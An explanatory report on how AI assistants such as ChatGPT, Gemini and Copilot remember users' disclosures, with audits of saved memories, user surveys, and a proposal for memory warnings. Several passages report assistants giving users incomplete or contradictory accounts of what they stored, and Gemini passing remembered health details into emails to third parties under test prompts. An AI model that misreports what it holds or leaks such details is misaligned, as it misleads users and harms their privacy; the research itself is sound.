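# Should AI assistants warn users about what they will remember?

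## How assistant memory works and what a warning would tell the user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot used to start each conversation more or less from scratch. Since 2024, the companies that run them have added assistant memory, which is information about a user that a system keeps after one conversation and can use in another. Memory saves users from repeating themselves, but a single remark made for one purpose can also turn up weeks later in a conversation about something else, often without the user having asked the system to keep it. One proposed remedy is to train the assistant to notice when a user discloses something sensitive and tell them what the system may keep.

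Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for help with an email asking their manager to let them start work an hour later for the next two months. They explain that a psychiatrist has diagnosed them with bipolar disorder and that the new medication makes mornings hard. The manager doesn't know about the diagnosis, and the user wants to keep it that way.

An assistant that does nothing about memory writes a good email. The draft mentions "a medical reason", proposes a review after two months, and leaves out the diagnosis. The user copies the text and closes the window without knowing whether the assistant will remember the diagnosis.

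An assistant with the proposed training writes the same email and adds: "Memory is on in this account, so your diagnosis may carry over into later chats. If you don't want that, you can delete this chat and check your saved memories. Next time you could use a temporary chat, which doesn't add to memory." This is a memory warning, an unrequested statement that the system may keep something the user has said or is about to say, along with what the user can do about it. Its value depends on whether it is true, which is hard to ensure because "keep" can mean at least six things.

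### Six ways a disclosure can persist

The diagnosis first persists within the current conversation. The model uses the earlier messages each time it answers, so it can still leave the diagnosis out of a third draft. At this stage nothing has carried over to another conversation, and a temporary chat works the same way.

A saved memory is a written entry about the user, such as "User has bipolar disorder," that the system stores during a conversation. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT stores these entries separately from the chat history. Deleting a conversation therefore does not necessarily delete an entry that came from it.

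Referencing past chats requires no such entry, because the system finds relevant information in old conversations and adds it to a new one. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they liked Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. The same mechanism could add the diagnosis to a conversation about planning the week.

In background synthesis, a process reads past chats and writes or revises a profile of the user. Because the process writes new text, the profile can contain conclusions the user never typed. For example, it might include a diagnosis for a user who mentioned only lithium and a psychiatrist. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that a wrong inference is harder to spot than a wrong fact. It is difficult to tell from the outside whether the assistant is using synthesis or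 looking things up, because OpenAI presents both to users as "chat history".

Stored logs are the company's copies of what the user typed, and they can exist without affecting what the assistant says next. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, regular chats stay in the account until the user deletes them. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already removed identifying details and separated them from the account, or must keep them longer for security or legal reasons.

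A company can also use conversations to train later models. Unlike memory, this changes the model for everyone and saves no note to the user's account. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from business, education or healthcare workspaces.

A warning that is true of one way an assistant keeps or uses information can easily be false of another. "I haven't saved that" may be accurate about saved memories, but background synthesis may still pick the information up later. "Temporary chats aren't saved" is true of memory and the visible history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A user who hears that their chats don't train the model may well conclude, wrongly, that the assistant won't mention their diagnosis next month.

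### From notes to a profile: ChatGPT since 2024

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of users in February 2024 and launched it that April. Its test announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), said users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself". Either way, the system wrote the entry during the conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes this early version as depending on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. But two audits of users' data, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), found that users had explicitly requested fewer than one in twenty entries.

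Because ChatGPT saved memories during the chat, the app could report them there. In September 2024, after feedback from the test, OpenAI added a notice reading "Memory updated". Users could hover over it and click through to everything the system had stored. If ChatGPT had saved the diagnosis, the user with the email would have had a prompt to look and a specific entry to delete. The notice appeared after the save and looked the same for a diagnosis as for a toddler's love of jellyfish (one of OpenAI's own examples), but it reported something that had happened.

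In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the list of saved memories. The company later called this the first version of "dreaming", its name for background synthesis. On June 4, 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a new system built on dreaming alone, first to paying users in the United States. Users of the new system see a memory summary, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes as a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel.

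OpenAI says background synthesis is more useful because written notes go stale and a system that only took notes forgot whatever it hadn't written down. The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's success at recalling relevant facts rose from 41.5% with saved memories in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the new system. A company has little reason to give up that improvement, so anyone designing a warning should probably assume that background synthesis will continue.

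Dreaming changes when memories are written, which matters for the warning. The memory writer, whichever part of the system decides what to store, works outside the conversation, possibly after the user has left. When the user types the diagnosis, the system may not yet have stored it or decided whether to, so the assistant can only predict what will be remembered. Even a correct prediction can become outdated, because a later pass may revise what an earlier one wrote.

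OpenAI's current help page does not mention the "Memory updated" notice. It describes the summary, which users can open at any time, and a "Sources" list that may appear under a response when ChatGPT has used personal context. The list can usefully show the past chat or saved memory behind an answer, but users see it only after ChatGPT has used the information. For the diagnosis, that might be weeks after the email and in front of someone else. OpenAI also says that the summary may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", and that Sources may not show every factor behind a response.

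On OpenAI's community forum, Deltarune complained in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* of no longer being able to see and manage memories item by item. Another person in the thread wrote, "Saved Memories are the database. Memory Summary is the dashboard." Most of the complaints came from people who used memory to store detailed working instructions and wanted the system to keep more. But someone checking whether the assistant had stored a diagnosis would also want the item-by-item list. According to a reply signed Mark G., OpenAI did not intend the summary to replace saved memories. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* include instructions for switching back to the older system, which OpenAI now calls "legacy".

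The company has also changed what it says about health information. In 2024 it said it was steering ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless the user asked. It now tells users on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it. Both statements can be true, since a system steered away from remembering something may still sometimes remember it. But an assistant that relied on the older statement would have told the user with the email not to worry.

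### What the current controls do

A warning's usefulness depends on the action it offers the user, and each of ChatGPT's controls does less than its name suggests. The table draws on the help pages already named, OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, and an OpenAI page on training settings.

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the chat | It leaves the account at once, and OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions | Any separate saved memory, and files saved elsewhere in the account |
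| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that entry to personalise answers | The original chat, and possibly a log of the entry for up to 30 days |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the matter less | The original source |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves, and saved memories |
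| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The information shown in the summary goes, and memory stops | Past chats, from which new memories can form if the user turns memory on again |
| Turns off "Improve the model for everyone" | OpenAI stops using the chats for training | Saved chats |
| Uses a temporary chat | The chat creates no memories and OpenAI does not train on it | Possibly a copy for up to 30 days |

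To remove the diagnosis completely, the user has to delete the chat and any saved memory, correct the summary, and check for the same information in other chats, files and connected apps. Even with memory off, OpenAI reserves the right to use context for limited safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations.

Temporary chat is the simplest option, but users have to select it when opening a new chat, so it doesn't protect anything they have already disclosed in a regular one. In 2024 a temporary chat did not use memory at all. Since August 2026 users have been able to choose a personalised version that reads existing memories without adding to them, and to save a temporary chat afterwards. Saving turns it into a regular chat, which can then add to memory. OpenAI introduced locked chats in October 2026. Locking a chat that mentions a psychiatric diagnosis hides the conversation and stops new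 messages in it from personalising regular chats, but does not remove what ChatGPT had already remembered.

### Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI

Gemini users can enter facts about themselves in a settings page or ask Gemini to remember them, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, and a "Your saved info" label usually appears under answers that use them. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* confirms that Gemini's separate memory of past chats is on by default. Gemini also has temporary chats, which do not appear in the user's history or personalise later answers, as 9to5Google (2025) reported at their launch.

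Copilot saves key details and preferences from conversations. With the relevant settings on, Microsoft can also use Copilot chats to personalise Bing and MSN, and can use chat history and saved memories to choose ads. For its older consumer app, Microsoft told users that turning off personalisation and memory would make Copilot forget its memories of their conversations. In the app it released on August 18, 2026, saved memories remain after memory is turned off until the user deletes them. Because the two settings have nearly the same name, a model that had learned the old rule would now wrongly tell users that turning memory off erases their saved memories.

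Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, an August 2026 comparison of company policies, reports that Meta can use conversations with its assistant to personalise content and ads across its services. Meta says it doesn't use conversations about health, politics or religion to personalise ads. It has also begun offering an Incognito Chat that it says stores no data.

### The proposal in four parts

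Companies already give some cautions that resemble a memory warning. Microsoft's privacy FAQ tells Copilot users not to provide sensitive personal data, including anything that might reveal their health status, if they would not want Microsoft to use it for the purposes it lists. But the FAQ is on a support page, which the user with the email would have to find before asking for help. Fortune (2024) reported a closer example: ChatGPT already discouraged users from sharing passwords or passport numbers. That caution appears in the conversation, but people rarely need to share a passport number to get a good answer, whereas the diagnosis helps the assistant judge what to ask the manager for. A memory warning is meant to let the user keep sharing such details while knowing what may happen to the information.

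The proposal is to train the model that talks to the user to do four things without being asked:

1. Notice a sensitive disclosure, meaning something the user tells the assistant that could harm or embarrass them, or someone else, if the system kept it or reused it elsewhere.
2. Judge whether the system will keep it, and in what form.
3. Say so in the conversation.
4. Offer an action that would change the outcome.

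A model can succeed at any three of these and fail at the fourth. It may have accurate information about how memory works but miss the disclosure because the user wrote "my lithium" and never named a condition. It may mistake a novelist's question about a bipolar character for a disclosure of the novelist's own diagnosis. It may also recognise a diagnosis but misjudge whether it will be stored, and so warn a user who has turned memory off, or stay silent because no saved memory has appeared, even though background synthesis has yet to process the chat.

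Even if the model gets both of those right, it still has to word the warning well and give it at the right time. A warning at the end of a long reply is effectively useless if the user has already copied the draft. A badly phrased one can sound like criticism of the user for mentioning the illness. Even when the warning is clear, accurate and well timed, the user may follow its advice to delete the chat and still have a saved memory of the diagnosis in their account.

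## What assistants keep, what users can see, and what can go wrong

The user with the email can't tell in advance whether ChatGPT will keep the diagnosis. OpenAI publishes rules about what its memory writer should save, but they don't show how often the system follows them. Some researchers have looked for evidence by reading the saved memories in data that ChatGPT users donated. Others have opened accounts for invented people, told several assistants about them and checked what information the assistants returned.

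### What ChatGPT saved about real users

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, by Dash and colleagues, studied data from 80 regular ChatGPT users who had exercised this right and donated their copies. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, 2,050 in all. Only 4% of these memories came right after a message asking ChatGPT to remember, store or forget something. ChatGPT saved the other 96% unasked. Yet OpenAI's documentation on memory uses the phrase "You're in control" five times, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

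The 4% is probably a little low. The researchers searched for requests by keyword, with terms such as "remember" and "add to memory", so they would have missed "from now on, call me Sam". The terms they list are also in English, although 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But the true figure is unlikely to be much higher. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, by Zaman and Hoque, found requests behind only 4.6% of entries in a different set of donated data, even though its search covered English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings.

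Most of the entries were not especially private. About 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, which can be as little as a name. About 7% contained special-category data, which includes health, religion and sexuality, and health was the most common kind. But 54% of participants had at least one special-category entry, and 35% had one about health. Participants with any saved memories had more than 30 each on average, so a type of entry that is rare overall can still appear in most people's accounts.

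These figures are rough, because OpenAI's model GPT-4o assigned the labels. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time, and the model's labels matched theirs 74% of the time on average. With that much disagreement, the estimate for a category as small as 7% could be much too high or much too low.

The legal categories also miss much that people would consider private. Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of entries. One of their examples is an entry recording that the user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. A user might mind that more than an entry with their name in it. They also found that 16% of entries did not follow directly from what the user had said.

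In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella studied a larger collection of 12,112 saved memories from 766 users in India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere. About 65% recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. Only 84 entries (0.7%), from 46 people, fell into a narrow "highly sensitive" group that included mental-health crises, addiction, immigration status and domestic violence. That is a tenth of the special-category share in the smaller study, but "highly sensitive" is defined much more strictly than "special-category".

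A few entries are still startling. One listed six drugs, most with doses, and another held the username and password for a student's database. Garimella was most surprised by the entries about other people. In the accounts of more than a quarter of the users, 703 entries contained identifying information about someone else, such as a child's name or an ex-partner's behaviour. These people can't see the entries or ask OpenAI to delete them, and a memory warning would never reach them. GPT-5 labelled the entries, and Garimella describes the work as a first pass that took a few hours and may contain errors.

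Zaman and Hoque compared 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan with the memories saved in the same accounts. Using a labelling model, they found personal health information in 21% of conversations and 41% of memory entries, which suggests that assistants are more likely to save health information than other information.

The detailed results don't support the paper's claim that memory disproportionately retains high-risk diagnoses. In 62% of those health entries, the main disclosure was something like age, gender or occupation. The same model also gave every conversation and memory entry a risk score, with the lowest score meaning no personal health data. By that measure, 18% of memory entries contained some, compared with 21% of conversations. The share with a high-risk disclosure, such as a stigmatised condition or the name of a clinic, was 3.6% in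 both. Saved memories therefore seem to contain about the same mix of health information as the chats they came from.

Saving does change the form of the information. In one of the paper's examples (with identifying details altered), a question about a cough becomes an entry beginning "User experiences a persistent dry cough". If the entry doesn't include a date, ChatGPT may treat last winter's cough as a current condition. The user with the email could have a similar problem if a temporary difficulty with mornings were saved as a permanent trait.

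Garimella reports 766 users with memories, as do Zaman and Hoque, but the two studies seem to have used the same donations, so neither can confirm the other. All of these entries come from ChatGPT's older system of saved memories. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT's data export no longer appears to include memory entries, which makes it hard to repeat this kind of study on background synthesis. When Zaman and Hoque tried the older system themselves, they also noticed that the "Memory updated" notice didn't appear every time ChatGPT saved something.

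### A test of five assistants with invented users

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, invented two people instead of using donated data. They gave each person 83 attributes, from a blood type and a favourite food to a bankruptcy and a history of self-harm. In June and July 2026 they opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They worked the attributes into everyday requests, such as help with an email or a lease, without asking the assistant to remember anything.

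Next they deleted the chat history but left memory in place. They then looked for the attributes by opening the memory page, asking "What do you remember about me?", and asking about each attribute directly. They counted an attribute as stored if any of these checks turned it up. In the table, the first two columns of figures are shares of the 83 attributes. The last is the share of direct questions that the assistant still answered correctly after the researchers had deleted its memory as well.

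| Assistant | Stored | Visible on the memory page | Answered correctly after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 26.7% |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |

(The paper's average across the five assistants implies the storage figure for Replika.)

In this test, ChatGPT stored 91% of the health attributes and all of the financial attributes and distressing life events, so it would probably have kept a diagnosis that a user mentioned while writing an email. Claude stored the least overall but kept all the financial attributes, so an assistant that stores less can still store sensitive information.

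In response to prompts designed to extract information, the assistants refused to reveal official identifiers 31% of the time and preferences 5% of the time. Someone who sees an assistant decline to repeat a passport number could easily assume that it protects a diagnosis in the same way.

Jarin and colleagues report that users can see about 20% less than the assistants store. That figure is the average difference, in percentage points, between the memory page and the answers to direct questions, and the difference varies widely between assistants. Claude's page showed as many attributes as direct questions revealed, while Gemini's and Copilot's pages showed none. ChatGPT's page listed 33 attributes, while all the checks together found 67.

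Asking an assistant for a summary did not reliably show what it had stored. When the researchers asked Claude what it remembered, it mentioned 5 attributes, although its memory page contained 21. In one case, Copilot denied having the user's birth date, then gave it in response to a different prompt. The researchers also found that most of the assistants stored more when personal details were in text the user had pasted from elsewhere.

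Deletion worked well in some services and poorly in others. The researchers deleted everything the settings allowed, waited 48 hours and asked again. Gemini and Claude, which had given the correct value in about 10% of their answers, almost stopped doing so. ChatGPT's rate fell from 35% to 27%, and Copilot's barely changed, from 25% to 24%. ChatGPT still produced details about estrangement from parents, drug use and ulcerative colitis. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to delete data permanently, so ChatGPT may have used information that was still awaiting deletion. But users who had just cleared its memory would hardly expect it to mention such details two days later.

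### Could the assistants have been guessing?

An assistant can answer questions about a user correctly without remembering anything, because a guess at someone's gender or language will often be right. Jarin and colleagues ran each set of questions three times and counted an attribute as stored if any answer was correct, so lucky guesses would push the storage figures up. To make such guesses less likely, they chose unusual values and combinations, such as a young adult with a rare chronic illness. The paper does not describe the obvious further check of asking the same questions from a new account that had no information about the invented person.

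The deletion results are a partial substitute. The researchers ran the deletion test twice on each assistant, supplying the same attributes in a different way each time. Copilot answered 24% of the direct questions correctly the first time and 2% the second. The right answers hadn't changed, so guessing alone should have produced similar scores. The low scores for Gemini and Claude also suggest that the answers were hard to guess, although those assistants may be less willing to guess.

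ChatGPT's scores, 27% and 28%, are hard to interpret. They could mean either that the information survived both deletions or that ChatGPT guessed at a steady rate. It could easily have guessed a person's gender, but it is unlikely to have guessed the colitis. Guessing probably inflates the scores somewhat but can't explain them entirely. The test used two invented people on free accounts, so any single percentage is less reliable than the broad findings that assistants store sensitive details without being asked and that some show users only part of what they have stored.

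### What users believe

A user who doesn't know that memory exists won't open the memory page, however complete it is. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study with 18 people, one participant was unsure whether there was a memory function. Another said "I don't know how it works", and even an AI researcher in the group had never used it.

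Surveys find similar gaps in what people know about their data more generally. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. About half knew they could delete their chat history. Fewer than a third knew they could opt out of having their chats used for training, and 7% had done so. More than a third (36%) wrongly thought that opting out would also remove what a model had already learned from them. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) found that its 267 American respondents seldom read chatbots' privacy policies and knew little about them. The researchers recruited partly through friends and colleagues, so the sample may not be typical.

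People who know little about the controls still regard their chats as private. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% said they discussed health with ChatGPT, and 35% discussed their finances. Users have good reason to share such details. Someone who asks about a drug interaction has to name the drugs, and the user with the email got a better draft by explaining the problem.

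Malki and colleagues asked people what they would share if it were relevant to the task. 93% were not at all willing to share banking details, but only 21% said the same of their health and medical history. People are most guarded about account numbers and contact details, and the assistants in *FORGETMENOT* also protected identifiers most. Both users and assistants protect health information less, which is a reason for warnings to prioritize diagnoses over passwords.

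The survey also suggests that information can change how people feel about a risk. Participants tended to worry most about the scenarios they had heard of least, such as a chatbot tricking someone into revealing bank details or a company selling predictions about a user's finances to credit agencies. They became concerned once the survey explained the risk. This is mildly encouraging for memory warnings, although people who express worry in a survey may not change what they type.

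Memory can encourage people to share more. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), users of companion apps said they had gradually revealed more, partly because the companion remembered earlier conversations and so felt closer. One of them was more careful with ChatGPT, which they compared to an "intelligent box". That difference may shrink if general assistants become better at remembering. But the participants in *What should AI forget?* (2026) had all wanted an AI to forget something they had told it.

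### Twelve people who had reason to disclose

*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how people weigh these things. It draws on interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States, most of whom regularly use assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The group is small and has unusually strong reasons to disclose, so the interviews can show how memory helps and harms people but not how many people it affects.

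Several participants told the assistant what they needed without naming a condition. One asked for wheelchair-accessible outings, and another mentioned little besides a screen reader. An assistant could infer a disability from either detail, but a memory warning triggered only by the names of conditions would miss both.

Seven of the twelve participants were glad that the assistant remembered their disability, because explaining it repeatedly was tiring. One blind participant was about to pay for ChatGPT because his or her free account kept losing this information. If a warning nudged these users to turn memory off, they would lose this benefit.

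Six participants found it easier to be open with an assistant than with people, mostly because they thought of it as a helper that wouldn't judge them. Three thought first of the company behind the assistant and told it less than they would tell a person they trusted. A memory warning reminds people in the first group that there is a company behind the assistant. One of the more cautious participants pointed out that being cautious was practical for someone with a sighted spouse and a paid interpreting service, which many blind people don't have.

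The interviewer also raised the idea of a control for each message that would let users decide what the assistant should keep. Four of the eight interviewees who discussed it said no. One explained that it is impossible to know in advance when a detail will be relevant. The same objection applies to a warning that asks users to decide when they disclose something, before they know which later conversation it might be useful in.

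### When information turns up in the wrong place

Taheri and colleagues analysed these experiences with contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, which requires that information flow as the norms of its original setting allow, not that it stay secret. Tran and colleagues list five things that describe such a flow: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information moves.

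In the email example, the user tells an assistant about their own health on the understanding that it will use the information for one request. A month later, the user might share their screen with the manager while planning a project, and the assistant might suggest avoiding early meetings because of the bipolar disorder. That would give the information to a new recipient. If the assistant instead mentioned the disorder in a private chat about dinner, the recipient would be the same, but the original terms didn't cover this use. Both would break the norms of the first conversation, even if nobody had hacked anything and the system had worked as its designers intended.

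The disabled participants had experienced milder versions of this. One had mentioned once that caregivers prepare things in the morning. After that, whenever the assistant suggested drinking a glass of water, it added that a caregiver should loosen the cap on the bottle. When the same person asked for a restaurant to visit with a friend, the assistant reminded them about a diet from a separate set of conversations. Another participant did research for clients, and the assistant began to treat a client's details as the participant's own, even naming employers the participant had never worked for.

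These documented cases come from 12 interviews, and most were more irritating than harmful. Nobody in the study described an assistant revealing a disability to an employer. One participant wondered whether an AI company had rejected them for an internship after looking at their chats, but had no evidence of this.

Some users don't object to an assistant reusing what they've disclosed. One participant with a spinal cord injury wouldn't mind if the assistant tailored advice meant for a friend to the participant's own injury. Another was happy for the assistant to bring up relevant earlier disclosures and wanted it to explain why. A rule that kept every health detail inside its original conversation would be too strict for these users.

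Their judgements fit contextual integrity well, but survey evidence for the theory is weaker. Tran and colleagues gave each participant 30 short scenarios in which some organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. The type of recipient (a hospital or a technology company) and the purpose (research or advertising) made no detectable difference. People cared whether they had consented and whether someone had removed identifying information. One explanation is that they disliked all the recipients. Another is that the survey asked about outside organisations, while the interviews were mainly about an assistant reusing information with the person who supplied it. Consent mattered under either explanation, and a warning is one way to ask for it.

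CIMemories (2026), a benchmark that Taheri and colleagues discuss, tests whether models with persistent memory violate contextual integrity. Other benchmarks measure how often a stored fact reappears in a domain where it doesn't belong. Jarin and colleagues point out that most of this work uses memory systems that researchers built themselves. The results may therefore not apply to commercial products, which can have stricter safeguards.

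For that reason they tried a commercial assistant. Gemini was the only one of their five assistants that would send an email on its own, so they tested whether it would include information from its memory in emails to other people. They counted a detail as a leak only if it appeared in the email but not in the current conversation.

Gemini disclosed the detail in question 32% of the time and revealed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once. These included a medical procedure after a miscarriage, heavy drinking with blackouts, and disinheritance after coming out as gay. Gemini didn't reveal most official identifiers. The results show that a commercial assistant can pass remembered health information to a third party. But the researchers used prompts that simulated an attack or an accident, and accounts that had stored more than usual, so it is still unknown how often assistants disclose remembered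 information in everyday messages.

### Other people, courts, advertisers and breaches

People who share an account can also share its memory. Taheri and colleagues spoke to one person who used a sibling's paid ChatGPT account, but they don't report that either sibling learned something private from it. Jarin and colleagues list shared accounts as a risk, especially where deletion is unreliable, but they don't measure how common shared accounts are. The danger still seems real for couples and families, because a partner who would never scroll through a year of chats might learn of a diagnosis when the assistant mentions it while they are planning a holiday.

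Courts can order companies to keep users' chats whether or not memory is on. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. For several months, the order applied to people who had nothing to do with the case and had deleted their conversations. Preserving data is different from handing it to the other side or reading it out in court, but a legal duty to preserve it can override a promise to delete it within 30 days.

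Conversations with a chatbot also lack some protections that people may take for granted. Legal privilege can keep what a client tells a lawyer out of court, but it doesn't normally cover what someone tells a general-purpose chatbot. Even so, 13% of the people surveyed by Tran and colleagues discussed legal matters with ChatGPT. Zaman and Hoque point out that a doctor's duty of confidentiality doesn't extend to a company that runs a chatbot. In the British survey by Malki and colleagues, 93% thought it possible for the authorities to use someone's chat history as evidence, but only 46% had heard of this possibility before. None of these studies measures how often courts or the police obtain chats.

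Microsoft and Meta already use conversations to choose ads, within the limits they set. A further worry is that a company might use a remembered illness to sell someone a remedy. When Malki and colleagues presented a scenario in which a company sold insights from health chats to advertisers, about half of the participants chose one of the two highest levels of concern. Garimella argues that memory would suit advertisers well because it records lasting facts about what people want and struggle with, but treats this as a subject for future research and reports no case of it.

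Tran and colleagues cite two leaks of chat logs. In December 2024, the chatbot provider WotNot exposed more than 340,000 files of private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system. In August 2025, researchers discovered that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that people had shared by link, some of which contained passport numbers and medical records.

*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) examined 100,342 conversations from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini and found private information in 8% of them. About 3% of the conversations with private information, or a few hundred, included health information. In longer chats, 60% of the private disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation, so a single notice at the start would come long before most of them. The sample included only chats that people had created links to, so these rates don't describe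 private conversations in general.

These exposures came from logs and shared links, not from assistant memory, but memory could make a future breach worse. A thief with a year of someone's conversations would have to search them to find a diagnosis, while a memory profile might state it in one line. Garimella makes this point about saved memories, and it applies at least as strongly to background synthesis, which combines details from many chats.

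A warning that offers only to turn memory off would therefore help with only some of these risks. Turning memory off could stop the assistant from bringing up the diagnosis in front of a partner or a manager, but it would do little to protect the user if a court ordered the company to hand over data or someone stole its database, because the company would still have the original chat.

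## Recognising a sensitive disclosure

A memory warning depends on a detector, meaning whatever part of the system identifies sensitive information in a message. If a user asks for help with an email and adds "my lithium makes mornings hard", the detector has to recognise that they have disclosed a psychiatric condition without naming it. It also has to recognise that a student who asks why lithium reacts with water has disclosed nothing. To do this, it must determine whether the message is about a real person, who that person is, and whether storing the information could harm or embarrass them.

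Checking for identifiers isn't enough to tell whether a message discloses something sensitive. The message about medication contains no name, number or address, while a request to translate a press release may contain many.

### What counts as sensitive

Privacy law defines sensitivity by type of information. Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about racial or ethnic origin, political and religious beliefs, health, biometrics, and sex life or sexual orientation. California's consumer privacy law also highlights precise location, account credentials, private communications and financial information, according to the summary in *What should AI forget?*, by Xu and colleagues. Such lists are easy to give a model as instructions, but they only loosely match what people worry about. For example, hay fever counts as health data, but neither list includes a user's fear that their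 spouse is about to leave.

Much privacy software looks for identifiers instead, usually under the name "personally identifiable information", or PII. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, ran a commercial PII detector on samples from WildChat, a public collection of a million chats whose users had agreed to share them. It found PII in over 70% of queries, mostly the names of people and organisations. Almost 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive topic that isn't PII, such as drug use or sexual preferences. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for microdosing, and the detector found nothing to flag. A memory warning triggered by identifiers would therefore appear in most conversations and still miss the cannabis. (The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, since some people may have used WildChat to keep sensitive requests away from their own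 accounts.)

Identifiers such as names and dates of birth matter a great deal when chats leak, because they show whose chats they are, but they matter less for assistant memory, which is already tied to a user's account. If an assistant mentions bipolar disorder in front of the user's manager, the manager will know whose diagnosis it is without any identifiers.

Xu and colleagues asked 146 American adults to describe times when they had told an AI something and later wished it would forget. The participants reported 179 incidents, which the researchers sorted into 15 categories. Six of these overlap with the legal lists: identifying information, health, finances, intimate and sexual information, cultural and ethnic background, and ideological beliefs. The other nine fall mostly outside them.

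| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Legal and administrative proceedings | Lawsuits, custody disputes, disciplinary procedures |
| Professional identity and career-sensitive information | A job search, poor performance, conflict at work |
| Romantic and intimate relationships | Crushes, cheating, doubts about a partner |
| Family and close-relation information | Private facts about children, parents or close friends |
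| Risky interpersonal relationships | Conflict with a neighbour, roommate or classmate |
| Emotionally vulnerable disclosure | Loneliness, shame, despair |
| Negative self-image | Feeling unattractive or incompetent |
| Adverse life events and traumatic experiences | Abuse, bereavement, eviction |
| Stigmatised or taboo activities | Drug use, addiction, adult-content work |

Some of these distinctions are too fine for any list of data types to capture. A user may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech but not that they are looking for another job. Both facts concern the user's career, but only the job search could get them into trouble with their boss.

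The researchers recruited only people who had wanted something forgotten, so the incidents show what kinds of information people regret sharing, not how often they regret it. The last 50 participants added no new categories, which suggests that the list is fairly complete for English-speaking Americans. But the list doesn't show which categories any one person wants protected. When 15 people tried FENCE, a memory gate that the researchers built on the taxonomy, four chose to protect all 15 categories. Another left professional background unprotected to avoid explaining it again in every chat.

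People disagree about how private the same text is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025), 677 people rated texts from a set of 250 blog posts, emails, reviews and forum messages on a scale from harmless to extremely private. Their overall agreement was 0.39, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were rating strangers' texts, and people may be more certain about their own. But even a detector that perfectly matched the average person would give some users warnings they found silly and fail to give others warnings they wanted.

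The users' definition is probably the best of the three for a memory warning because it came from people thinking about what an AI should forget, though it is also the hardest to implement in software.

### Pattern matching and small models

The simplest detector compares each message with fixed patterns, such as an @ sign between two strings of text or 16 digits in a row. This is fast and cheap, but it depends on people typing things in the expected form. WildChat's curators had already cleaned the collection with Presidio, a rule-based tool from Microsoft, before Mireshghallah and colleagues found PII in most of it. They report that Presidio often misses badly formatted details. The commercial detector they used made different mistakes. It labelled bits of computer code as web addresses, and none of the strings it labelled as international bank account numbers were bank account numbers.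 (Most were access tokens for online services, which are worth protecting too.)

Wang, Si and colleagues (2026) report much better figures in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*. Their memory system, which separates private details from everything else before storing them, found 99.2% of the private details (its recall), and 96.5% of its flags were right (its precision). But the conversations were synthetic. A language model played each user and revealed details from the same 37 types the system was looking for. The system's rules also worked alongside GPT-5.2, which built the memories, so these figures don't measure pattern matching alone.

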